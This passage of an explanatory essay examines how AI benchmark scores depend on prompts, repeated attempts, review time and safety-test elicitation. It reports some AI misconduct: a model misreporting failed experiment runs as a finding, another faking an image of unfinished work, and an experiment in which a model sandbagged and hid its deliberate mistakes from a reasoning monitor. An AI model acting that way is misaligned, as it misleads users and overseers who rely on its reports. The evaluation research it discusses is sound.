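Prompt tuning can involve far more than six setups, because software can now write many candidate prompts, test them on benchmark questions and improve the best ones. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call the resulting overestimate of the best prompt's score the "winner's curse" in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. They tuned prompts for eleven open-weight models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and found that reporting the best prompt's score could change whether a tuned prompt appeared better than the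 default.

Reporting only the best of several trained models can bias a score in the same way as reporting only the best of several prompts. Training involves chance, so two runs with the same design produce models that score differently. Bajgar and colleagues criticised machine-learning papers for reporting only the best model, often without giving the number trained. Nearly all papers at the ICLR 2017 conference reported experiments, but only 11 contained the words "confidence interval".

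A company that privately tests many versions of a model on a public benchmark and publishes only the highest score has the same advantage as the company with ten prompts. If it releases the winning version, users should expect somewhat less than the published score. If it releases another version, as Meta did, the published score is for a different model from the one users get.

### Choosing on one set of tasks and reporting on another

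The remedy is to choose the setup on one set of tasks and report its score on a different set. Testers can then try as many setups as they like, because a setup that scored well by luck on the first set has no advantage on the second.

Bajgar and colleagues give a formula for the result. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected score on the second set of the setup that won on the first is

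μ + ρ × σ × m(H)

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the setups' scores on the second set. The correlation ρ measures how well the first set predicts the second. If ten setups have a standard deviation of 3 points on both sets and ρ is 0.5, the winner will be 4.6 points above average on the first set but only 2.3 on the second. Half of its apparent advantage was luck. If all the setups are equally good, ρ is zero and the advantage disappears. In some of Bajgar and colleagues' own experiments, the correlation was almost zero.

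OpenAI's work on ARC-AGI-3 roughly followed this approach. The company tested retained reasoning and compaction on the public games, and ARC Prize then ran Astra with these features on a separate, semi-private set. So the jump from 62.7% to 99.9% can't come from settings that happened to suit the test games. OpenAI did pick the effort level from results on the semi-private games, but that added only 1.3 points over maximum effort.

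Splitting a benchmark leaves fewer tasks for each purpose, so the reported score is less precise. Zhang and colleagues reduce this problem by splitting the tasks many times. After tuning, they freeze a shortlist of prompts and set aside tasks that were not used in the tuning. In each split, one part of these tasks sets each prompt's weight and the other part supplies the scores. They average the results over all splits and calculate a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from the selection.

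The paper's method does not necessarily estimate the best prompt's score. In the main experiments, the weights are proportional to e^s, where s is a prompt's score between 0 and 1. Two prompts that score 60% and 50% therefore get weights of 52.5% and 47.5%, so the result is close to a plain average. A company that will use only the better prompt needs a rule that selects only that prompt, but the paper's proofs don't cover a strict choice of the highest score without further conditions.

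A second set of tasks protects against bias only if testers don't use it to choose the setup. If they look at the result, change the prompt and try again, they are using the second set to choose, and they need a third set for the final score.

### What a published score should state

The CORE-Bench team asks AI companies to disclose the scaffold behind every result. To interpret a score, a reader also needs to know:

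- which version of the model the testers used, whether users can get it, and whether another model answered any of the tasks;
- which version of the benchmark they ran, how many tasks it had, and which files and instructions came with them;
- the scaffold, tools, reasoning effort and limits on time, tokens or turns;
- the number of attempts per task, and whether the score is an average, an any-of-N score or the result of a selector;
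- who or what graded the work, and any corrections to the grades;
- how many setups and model versions the testers tried, and whether they chose among them on the same tasks;
- the margin of error and the cost per task;
- any differences in these conditions between the models in a comparison.

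## From test score to everyday use

Outside a test, there is usually no oracle to identify the correct answer, so somebody has to check a model's work before using it. Experts took 109 minutes on average to review a GDPval deliverable. At that rate, reviewing four attempts would take 436 minutes, longer than the 404 minutes an expert takes on average to do the task without AI.

### The time it takes to check

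Patwardhan and colleagues calculated how much time a model saves an expert who reviews all of its work. The expert gives the task to the model and reviews the result. If it isn't good enough, the expert asks for a new attempt, and after n failures does the task without the model. The calculation needs four numbers, here averages for GDPval's 220 public tasks:

- H, the time the expert needs to do the task, is 404 minutes;
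- R, the time to review one deliverable, is 109 minutes;
- M, the time GPT-5 takes to produce one, is about 4.5 minutes;
- w, the chance that a deliverable is good enough, is 39%, the rate at which GPT-5's work beat the professional's outright.

Each attempt costs M + R, or 113.5 minutes. The expert always pays this for the first attempt, but pays for a second only if the first fails, which has probability 1 − w, and for a third only if both fail, which has probability (1 − w)². The expert does the task personally only if all n attempts fail. The expected time is therefore

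T = (M + R) × (1 + (1 − w) + … + (1 − w)^(n−1)) + (1 − w)^n × H.

The sum in the middle equals (1 − (1 − w)^n)/w, so the formula simplifies to

T = (M + R)/w + (1 − w)^n × (H − (M + R)/w).

With one attempt, the expected time is 113.5 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, a speed-up of 1.12 over working without the model. With unlimited attempts, the expert never has to do the task unaided, and the expected time is 113.5/0.39, or 291 minutes, a speed-up of 1.39. GPT-5 produces a deliverable 90 times as fast as the expert does, but the expert loses nearly all of this advantage to reviewing the output and redoing the work. If the model took no time, the speed-up with one attempt would rise only to 1.14.

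The simplified formula also shows when retrying pays. As n grows, (1 − w)^n shrinks. This lowers the total time if H is greater than (M + R)/w and raises it otherwise. The break-even win rate is

w = (M + R)/H = 113.5/404 = 28%.

Each attempt takes 113.5 minutes and has a chance w of saving 404 minutes. An attempt therefore saves time on average only if w is above 28%, whether it is the first or a later one.

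| Model | Win rate | Speed-up, one attempt | Speed-up, unlimited attempts | Cost advantage, one attempt | Cost advantage, unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 | 1.28 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 | 1.39 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

GPT-4o slows the expert down. An expert who insisted on a winning deliverable from it would need eight attempts on average and spend almost 15 hours on a task that normally takes less than seven. For GPT-5, the break-even win rate is lower in money than in time, at 24%, because an expert's work on a task costs $361, a review costs $86 and a model run costs less than a dollar.

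These thresholds are rough. The paper's own summary table gives an average of 9.49 hours (about 569 minutes) for the same 220 tasks, not 404 minutes, which lowers the break-even to 20%. The review time is also uncertain. The person who assigned the task may need less time than the graders, who had to read the request and the reference files first. But someone who has to sign a contract or send a budget to a client may check it more carefully than a grader would.

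The win rate also counts ties and usable but weaker work as failures. Other experts rated only about 29% of GPT-5's losing deliverables as bad or catastrophic, which suggests at most 18% of all its deliverables were unusable. An expert who accepted the other 82% would need about 186 minutes with one attempt, a speed-up of 2.2. The calculation leaves out the consequences of serious mistakes that the reviewer misses, which Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge can be severe in some fields.

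### When the first attempt fails

The formula gives every attempt the same chance of success, so a failed attempt doesn't change the estimated chance that the next one will succeed. But if some tasks are much harder for the model than others, a failure is evidence that the task is one of the hard ones.

Suppose GPT-5 has a 78% chance of success on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest. Its average is still 39%, and the speed-up with one attempt is still 1.12, but further attempts now reduce the speed-up.

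| Attempts before the expert takes over | Time if every task has a 39% chance | Time if half have 78% and half have 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 minutes | 360 minutes |
| 2 | 333 minutes | 395 minutes |
| 3 | 317 minutes | 446 minutes |
| 4 | 307 minutes | 502 minutes |

In the mixed case, most of the tasks that fail once are impossible ones, so a second attempt succeeds only 14% of the time, half the break-even rate. With three attempts, the expert is slower than without the model. Whether retrying is worthwhile therefore depends on the success rate among tasks that have already failed, which can't be calculated from the average win rate. GDPval collected three graded attempts per task, enough to estimate this rate, but reports only the average.

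They argue in a footnote that their formula, if anything, understates the model's usefulness. After a failure, a professional can change the prompt to correct the error, which should raise the chance of success, and the next review should go faster because the professional already knows the task. Both points are reasonable. If a second review takes half as long, the success rate needed to break even on a second attempt drops to about 15%, so in the mixed example retrying would almost be worthwhile. A better prompt could also make some of the impossible tasks possible. The paper doesn't measure either effect, and the formula doesn't count the time spent writing the new prompt.

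Patwardhan and colleagues make another simplification that probably matters more. They call the last step "fix it yourself" but count the full 404 minutes an expert needs to start over, as if the failed deliverable were worthless. A failed deliverable is often still useful. For example, a spreadsheet with one wrong late fee takes minutes to correct. If a repair takes half as long as starting over, one attempt followed by a repair takes about 237 minutes, a speed-up of 1.7. A second attempt before the repair would raise the total to 258 minutes, so people who can repair a draft have less reason to ask for another one.

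### Getting it right every time

Users who don't review every result need a model that succeeds consistently. The all-of-N score measures this by counting a task as solved only if all N attempts succeed. It comes from tau-bench, a 2024 benchmark by Yao and colleagues in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks on a single attempt, and it completed fewer than a quarter of the shop's tasks in all eight attempts.

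Current models are more dependable, but a model that completes a task once still may not complete it every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* tested models twenty times on each of 507 business tasks, and even the most reliable model completed fewer than half of the tasks on all twenty attempts. Those tasks are long and involve tools, so failures can have many causes.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) removed most of these complications. The benchmark, which Google published in November 2026, has 544 questions that most people find easy, and models answer in a single turn without tools. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four closely related variants, and a model passes a group only if it is consistently right across the variants and across repeated tries.

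The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on one try. When they had to be consistent, they passed an average of 85.8% of the groups. The highest consistency score was 92.4%, which Rojas (2026) attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. The same five models passed every group when one success in four tries was enough, so they were able to answer the questions but did not always do so. Among all 18 models, the difference between the two group scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

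Most of the errors (73%) were in visual perception, where longer reasoning helped much less than it did with text and symbols. A user could therefore get more consistent results by typing out the numbers in a photographed table than by choosing a higher reasoning setting.

Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong at least once in four tries, so error rates on ordinary easy questions are probably lower. But if errors are independent, even a 3% chance of error on each question would leave only a 54% chance of answering twenty in a row correctly.

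In this benchmark, the gap comes from variation between tries and between similar questions. Missing material can't explain it, because each question contains everything the model needs. The group score combines both kinds of variation, so it doesn't show how much of the gap would remain if a user repeated exactly the same question.

### Epoch AI's own work

GDPval supplies the files and describes the task in full, whereas an employee often has to find out what a task involves. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, tested models on work that its own staff do. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would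 get. It made one attempt per task without human help.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees' work, but Epoch would have rejected every one of their deliverables or sent it back for revision. The score may overstate how close the models came to Epoch's standard, because the criteria they met could be the easier ones. In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two newer models and four others, and again none met the standard.

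In two of the failures that Hong and colleagues describe, the information was available but the models used it badly. In one task, Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and then presented these failures as an important finding about those models. In another, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart. Two examples are too few to tell how common this was across the 11 tasks.

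The design can't separate the possible causes. To measure the effect of context, Epoch would have to run the same tasks again with a complete brief and all the relevant files. To measure the effect of extra attempts, it could have each model make four attempts at each task and let an employee choose one. Choosing among attempts might help a lot with charts, which a designer can compare at a glance, and less with a research report whose errors take hours to find.

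One attempt without help is also a stricter condition than many employees face. In an earlier test of a single researcher's job, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* gave a 50% chance that by late 2028 or early 2029 a model would write a publishable article from supplied data on its "first try", which included two rounds of comments from Epoch's staff.

Hong and colleagues left a simple chart-making task out of the October results because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart in one attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models can already do keeps a benchmark difficult, but the average then understates how much of Epoch's work models can handle.

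### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, developed by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale, consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields including product design, architecture, animation and data analysis. Each comes with the client's brief and files, and the work a professional delivered. Human evaluators decide whether the AI's version is at least as good as the professional's, and the share of projects that pass is the automation rate.

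The best agent automated 2.5% of the projects when the benchmark came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The previous best published result was 4.17%, for Opus 4.6.

The testers gave these agents generous conditions. Each had a Linux computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and, when needed, a powerful graphics chip. The models ran in Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that developers use, with an added tool for operating programs by mouse and keyboard. A separate critic agent opened the files, compared the work with the brief and sent it back for revision until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because of its higher prices.

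Part of the rise from 4.17% to 15.8% may therefore come from the setup. The Center for AI Safety reports that the critic improved results, but gives no scores without the critic. It also hasn't yet studied how the automation rate changes with the budget. These results can't show how much the repeated revisions contributed.

Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original GDPval comparison, won or tied 47.6% of the time, far above 15.8%. The number of attempts probably doesn't explain the difference, because GDPval's headline score averages single attempts with no selector, while the Remote Labor Index agents could revise their work several times. Missing files are not an obvious cause either, because those agents also received the client's material. The benchmarks used different models and differ especially in the type of work, since many of the freelance projects require 3D modelling or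 video editing. The clients' briefs may also have left out preferences that the professionals learned by talking to the clients, but no experiment has tested this.

The break-even formula applies here too, if the expert's only choices are to accept the agent's work or redo it. With a success rate of 15.8%, trying Fable 5 first saves time only if running the agent and checking its work take less than about 16% of the time a professional would need for the project. In GDPval, models do best on tasks that take a person less than two hours, so there is little time to save. On the Remote Labor Index, the success rate does not fall as projects get longer, so a long animation project may be worth giving to an agent first if a client can judge the result in a few minutes.

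The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge that opens both deliverables in the proper programs. The testers adjusted the judge's threshold until its overall pass rate for four earlier models was about the same as the humans' 3.3%, then used the judge on newer models.

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

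About two-thirds of the GPT-5.5 deliverables the judge accepted were not good enough, even assuming it accepted every good one. A user who relied on the judge to pick the finished work would often receive something unusable. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, and only someone who opened the 3D model could see that it was crude and unfinished. The judge still ranked the AI models in almost the same order as the humans did, so it is more useful for comparing them than for deciding whether to accept an individual deliverable.

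### Products with their own selectors and files

In everyday use, some products make several attempts on the user's behalf. In 2025, Google's Deep Think and xAI's Grok 4 Heavy began to explore several lines of reasoning in parallel before giving one answer. The same year, OpenAI let users of its coding product Codex request several versions of a change and choose one. When a product chooses automatically, the user reviews only one result, so extra attempts add computing costs but no review time.

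GDPval's averages give a rough estimate of when best-of-N sampling saves money. For an expert who makes one request and redoes failed work, each percentage point of win rate saves about four minutes, or $3.61, per task. A run of GPT-5 cost about 76 cents, so the three extra runs in best-of-4 cost $2.28. They pay for themselves if they raise the win rate by more than 0.6 points, not counting the cost of the judge. In GDPval, prompting, web access and best-of-4 together raised the win rate by five points, which would save about 20 minutes, or $18, per task.

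Leading models now cost far more per run. Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort averages $26.54 per task on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. At that price, three extra runs cost about $80 and would have to raise the win rate by 22 points to break even. This is only a rough guide, because the index contains different tasks from GDPval, but it suggests that best-of-N makes most sense with cheaper models or settings, or for work where failure is expensive.

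Fable 5.2 also takes about 45 minutes per task. In *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, O'Shei (2026) considers it better suited to jobs that can run overnight, such as checking software or analysing legal documents, than to work in which a person waits for each answer. If a GDPval task took the model as long and the expert did nothing else while waiting, the break-even win rate would rise from 28% to 38%. An expert who did other work in the meantime would lose only the 109 minutes of review, so the break-even would be 27%.

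Automated tests change the calculation more, because failed attempts no longer need a human review. This example assumes that a task takes an expert 404 minutes, that the model makes ten attempts in parallel, and that tests reliably identify the good ones. The expert reviews one that passed, or does the task if none did. In the earlier example, where half of the tasks are impossible for the model, retrying without tests made the expert slower. With tests, the expected time falls to about 261 minutes, from 360 with one untested attempt. If each attempt has a 39% chance of success on every task, it falls to about 116 minutes, which is 3.5 times as fast as the expert working alone.

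Software comes closest to these conditions, since many projects already have test suites that a coding agent can run repeatedly. A developer with a good suite may get better results than they would expect from the model's single-attempt benchmark score. But the tests have to cover what matters. In OWE-Bench, choosing software by its score on the provided cases captured only about a third of the possible gain. Somebody also has to write and maintain the tests.

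A firm may also have better material than a benchmark supplies, such as last year's report, the client's earlier corrections and a colleague who knows which of two conflicting figures is current. In OfficeQA Pro, agents scored 13 to 21 points higher when they received only the needed pages instead of the full collection. An employee who knows where those pages are can attach them and get a similar benefit. On a task of GDPval's average length, a gain of 13 points would save about 53 minutes, so attaching the files saves time overall if finding them takes less than that.

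Written guides take more work to prepare, but a firm can reuse them. In SkillsBench, specialists' guides raised success rates by about ten points, even excluding the ten tasks that gained most. If an expert takes two working days to write a guide, and it has the same effect on tasks of GDPval's average length, 24 tasks are enough to save the time spent writing it. A firm that does such a task every week would recover that time in about six months, if its procedures don't change in the meantime.

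## Why safety tests look for the highest score

Many safety tests look for the best result a model can produce, and some report any-of-N scores. This is because a criminal who uses a model to break into a company's network may need only one success and can discard the failures, while a firm that uses one for its accounts needs it to succeed on most tasks.

### Ruling out a dangerous ability

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, sets thresholds called High and Critical. A model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level. A weak test is dangerous under such a standard because a low score may come from a poor prompt or a small budget. A developer that mistakes that score for a lack of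 ability may release the model with too few safeguards.

Two tests of Astra gave very different results. The security company Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved none of the company's hardest group of challenges. OpenAI's safety report on the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), adds that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts gave Astra web access, its "Ultra" reasoning setting and up to 64 helper agents. It broke into a weakened build of a browser after 29 hours and adapted the attack to the official release in another 12. The results may differ because of the setup or because the targets were not equally difficult, but one success was enough to show that Astra could break into the browser.

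A tester learns much less from a failure than from a success. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will probably fail all ten of a tester's attempts, but its users may try millions of times. To be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 failures in a row, or 2,995 for a rate below 0.1%. Few testers can make that many attempts if each takes hours.

Safety testers can also make the task easier, because failing with generous help is stronger evidence of limited ability than failing without it. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model predicts how single changes to a protein affect its function, and it receives laboratory measurements for about half of the changes. OpenAI argues that open-ended design is harder than this task, so a low score may indicate limited ability. Astra scored 0.40, below the threshold of 0.60.

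OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, since better prompts, further training or longer runs might bring out more capability. The AI Security Institute's finding that tests with small token budgets understate what models can do is one reason to leave a wide margin above the measured score.

More attempts do not help if a model is sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The experiment shows that Astra can hide an ability when told to, but it does not show that Astra does so unprompted.

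### When failures are costly

An any-of-N score reflects practical capability only if failed attempts carry no penalty and someone can recognise a success. Hacking often meets the second condition, because intruders can usually tell when they have got into a system. But a novice asking for laboratory advice may be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one without trying both, so an any-of-100 score would overstate how much the advice helps them.

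The ability to check matters even more in long projects. If a model gets each step of a ten-step plan right 80% of the time, one pass through the plan succeeds 11% of the time. Three complete passes, with a check only at the end, raise this to 29%. If the user can check every step and try each one up to three times, the chance of success is 92%.

OpenAI makes a related assumption about biological weapons. It expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over several steps, so it worries less about a single harmful answer that gets past one of its defences.

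Failed attempts can also expose an attacker. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that a failure leads to detection, which ends the attack. A further attempt takes place only if all earlier ones failed unnoticed. For independent attempts, the chance of success within N attempts is therefore

p × (1 − q^N)/(1 − q), where q = (1 − p)(1 − d).

The table shows the result for up to 100 attempts.

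| Success rate per attempt | No failures detected | 1% detected | 10% detected | 50% detected | All detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 44% | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| 10% | >99% | 92% | 53% | 18% | 10% |
| 90% | >99% | >99% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

The column without detection gives the any-of-100 score, and the column where every failure is detected gives the single-attempt score. Most real attacks fall between the two. If nobody notices failures, a model with a 10% success rate is almost as dangerous as one with a 90% rate. If defenders detect half of the failures, the model with the 90% rate is about five times as likely to succeed. A safety report that gives only any-of-N scores would not show this difference.

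Detection limits only the attempts made against the real target. An attacker who can get a copy of the software can practise on it privately, so any-of-N is a reasonable measure for that stage. The remaining cost is mostly computing. If a run costs $50 and succeeds 1% of the time, a success costs $5,000 on average.

The same arithmetic applies to a model's defences. One of OpenAI's tests uses an all-of-N score: an attacker gets several attempts to obtain harmful help, and the model passes only if it resists every time. In another test, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that hide malicious instructions in outside material, up from 96.23%. If the attacks were independent and each had the average chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 would succeed is 19% at the new rate and 98% at the old one. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better.

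### What developers report

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared how seven AI developers tested their models for dangerous abilities.

| Developer | Repeated attempts in safety tests |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Any-of-30 for hacking tasks, any-of-5 for long-form virology questions |
| OpenAI | Any-of-12 for hacking tasks, majority vote of 32 for multiple-choice biology questions, often a single attempt for AI self-improvement |
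| Google DeepMind, Meta | None mentioned |
| DeepSeek, xAI, Zhipu AI | No tests reported |

The measures in OpenAI's row differ for a good reason. In capture-the-flag hacking challenges, the model has to obtain a hidden piece of text, which proves that it succeeded. A correct multiple-choice answer is weaker evidence because it may be a guess. With four options, random guessing would give an any-of-32 score of 99.99%. A majority vote avoids this problem, but it gives no upper limit because it can score below a single attempt.

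The two companies' hacking scores are not comparable because one counts a task as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds, and the other if any of 30 does. A model with a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt would score 46% with 12 attempts and 79% with 30.

Both companies also tested versions without safety mitigations, but neither reported training a model further on the dangerous subject. Someone who obtained a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, could train it that way.

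OpenAI's 2026 report on Astra presents results in several ways. For SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, it gives single-attempt and any-of-4 scores, along with the total tokens used across all four attempts. For ExploitGym, it plots the success rate against the number of tokens written.

ExploitBench, another hacking benchmark, unusually combines the marks from five attempts at each software flaw. An attempt can earn up to 16 marks for progress towards taking control of the program, and one that achieves full control earns all 16. The score counts every mark that at least one attempt earned, so it can be higher than that of any single attempt. For example, if one attempt earns five marks, another earns six, and three of these are the same, the two together receive eight.

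Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspects that the model's familiarity with old flaws inflated the score. On one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded with a different one it remembered.

Refusals complicate these tests too. A refusal hides whether the model knows the answer, and someone who gets around the safeguards may obtain it. In one test of 60 biology questions, Astra's reported scores correspond to 38 right answers, 16 refusals or deliberately incomplete answers, and six errors. The result depends on how testers treat the 16:

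| Treatment of refusals | Score |
|---|---|
| Counted as wrong | 63.3% |
| Left out | 86.4% |
| Counted as right | 90.0% |

OpenAI's threshold for this test is 80%, so whether Astra exceeds it depends on how refusals are treated. OpenAI publishes the first and last figures and bases its decision on the last. Using the last figure is cautious about refusals, but a better prompt might still correct some of the six errors.

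OpenAI avoids the problem in its tests for the Critical threshold by also using a version of the model trained not to refuse. That version does not always score higher. On the protein test, it scored 0.35 and the ordinary model scored 0.40, and OpenAI reported the higher result.

Outside testers may have little time for elicitation. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the nonprofit had access to the model from 26 October, shared preliminary findings four days later and issued a final report on 13 November. It still found a serious weakness. With OpenAI's separate safety filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests in a test of evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test.

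### Budgets in safety tests

In his 2026 conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, the AI researcher Noam Brown argues that single scores hide trends in both capability and safety, because results increasingly depend on how much computation a model uses to answer. He proposes plotting performance against the amount of computation used, and wants companies to revise their preparedness frameworks to account for realistic use with large amounts of computation.

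If a model stays below a danger threshold with $10 of computation per task but crosses it with $1,000, its safety classification depends on the budget. This is a practical problem for products with parallel reasoning, such as Google's Deep Think, because a test of the underlying model at an ordinary setting could miss what the product can do.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, considers a single score sufficient if the test had a reasonable budget and extra spending hardly changes the result. If extra spending still brings large gains, the measure has to take spending into account. METR describes a model's ability as a function s(x), the score it reaches with expenditure x. The inverse function gives the expenditure needed to reach a certain score. This expenditure may be more useful for safety purposes than the score, because testers can compare it with what a lone criminal,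 a gang or a government could afford.

Costs often rise steeply as scores improve. In the repeated-sampling experiments that Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* discusses, each extra percentage point between about 20% and 80% multiplied the cost by a roughly constant factor. If ten times the budget adds 20 points, raising a score from 30% to 70% takes 100 times the budget. At first, therefore, only the richest attackers may be able to achieve some dangerous results. But that protection can fade quickly. On SRE-Bench, Astra achieved a much higher any-of-4 score than Sol with about a quarter of the output tokens.

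### Success on every run

In December 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from a test in which the number of attempts no longer mattered. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in, the hardest the institute had built. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

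The two successful models have single-attempt, any-of-N and all-of-N scores of 100% on this network. With 12 successes in 12 runs, the true success rate under these conditions is unlikely to be below about 78%, the lower limit at 95% confidence.

It is uncertain how the models would do under other conditions. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what users of the public versions could achieve. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Detecting failed attempts offers little protection against a model that rarely fails, but the fastest run took more than five hours, which could give an alert security team time to stop an attack in progress.

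### How rare successes become common

Many developers train models with reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a checker grades them, and the training makes the successful kind of attempt more likely. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, gives a formula for an idealised version. If a model solves a problem with probability p before training, its probability afterwards is

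p × e^β / (p × e^β + 1 − p),

where β measures the strength of the training. This multiplies the odds of success by e^β. If that factor is 100, a success rate of 0.1% rises to 9%, 1% to 50% and 10% to 92%. A rate of zero stays at zero.

Real training uses small samples. In GRPO, the method Zhou studied, the model makes eight attempts at a problem and learns from the differences between their grades. If all eight fail, the model learns almost nothing from that problem. This happens 43% of the time when the success rate is 10%, and 92% of the time when it is 1%. Meanwhile, training on other problems keeps changing the model, and may make the right answer even rarer before any attempt finds it.

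Developers can use more computation to find good answers and then train the model to produce them directly. Repeating this cycle is called iterated distillation and amplification. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* describes it as a possible route to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to create better ones, but calls the effects of such training ambiguous. If the cycle works, a later model could do with little computation what today requires an extensive search.

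### Whether training narrows a model's reach

Reinforcement learning may also make some problems harder for a model to solve. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues reported that it could raise the single-attempt score while lowering the any-of-N score for large N. According to Zhou's summary, this happened with several training methods, model families and kinds of task. The finding suggests that such training mainly makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already find, and that the model may lose some of the rarer ones.

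Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model, on competition mathematics and then had it attempt each test problem 256 times. The scores after training are averages of three training runs.

| Model | One attempt | Any-of-4 | Any-of-16 | Any-of-64 | Any-of-256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.2% | 22.4% | 39.2% | 57.8% | 69.1% |
| After ordinary training | 25.1% | 36.8% | 49.6% | 60.8% | 68.3% |
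| After modified training | 29.0% | 42.9% | 58.0% | 67.9% | 73.0% |

Ordinary training more than doubled the single-attempt score, but the advantage shrank with more attempts and disappeared by 256. At that point the score was 0.8 points lower than without the training, which is about the normal variation between training runs. On MATH-500, an easier set of problems, the share solved in at least one of 256 attempts rose slightly, from 96.2% to 97.2%.

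The stronger evidence comes from problems that the original model solved in fewer than 10% of its attempts but had more than a 40% chance of solving at least once in 256 attempts. Ordinary training lowered the any-of-256 score on these problems by 39 points.

The modified training prevented nearly all of this loss. The original model first made eight attempts at each training problem. If all eight failed, the method kept the trained model close to the original on that problem instead of applying the usual training. So reinforcement learning does not necessarily narrow the range of problems a model can solve.

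Zhou's study covers only one model and only mathematics. Its tables are also hard to reconcile, because they list an average of 654 lost problems in the hard group but only 201 in all groups combined. The two counts must have different bases. Some of the original model's rare successes may also have been lucky guesses, and losing those would not be a real loss.

If the effect also occurs in dangerous subjects, testing only the finished model could miss some abilities. A developer looking for the highest score would also have to test the version from before reinforcement learning.

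### Any-of-N as a forecast

Today's any-of-N score might predict a later model's single-attempt score. In Zhou's main experiment, the single-attempt score after ordinary training was 25.1%, close to the original model's any-of-4 score of 22.4%. On MATH-500, the single-attempt score after training was 74.1%, between the original model's any-of-4 score of 61.0% and its any-of-16 score of 82.0%. The N that would have given the right forecast differed between the two benchmarks, and nobody could have known it in advance.

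Irregular's tests on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long hacking tasks, include a similar case. GPT-5.6 Sol solved six of the tasks at least once, with an average success rate of 27%. Irregular reports an average of 59% for GPT-6 Astra, almost exactly the share of tasks that Sol had solved at least once. That share would have been an accurate forecast of Astra's average, but the average doesn't come only from doing Sol's six tasks more reliably. Astra solved nine tasks at least once, including at least three that Sol never had.

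Other results show that one model's any-of-N score does not limit what the next model can do. On Zero Energy, Sol never succeeded, but Astra succeeded in every completed run. Even a newer version of the same model can make a test out of date. After AISI first tested Claude Mythos Preview, it received a newer version, which became the first to complete both simulated networks that AISI was using at the time.

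A high any-of-N score on a dangerous task shows that a model can sometimes complete it, which gives developers reason to prepare for a successor that does so reliably. Repeated failure gives them much less reason to expect that the successor will fail too.

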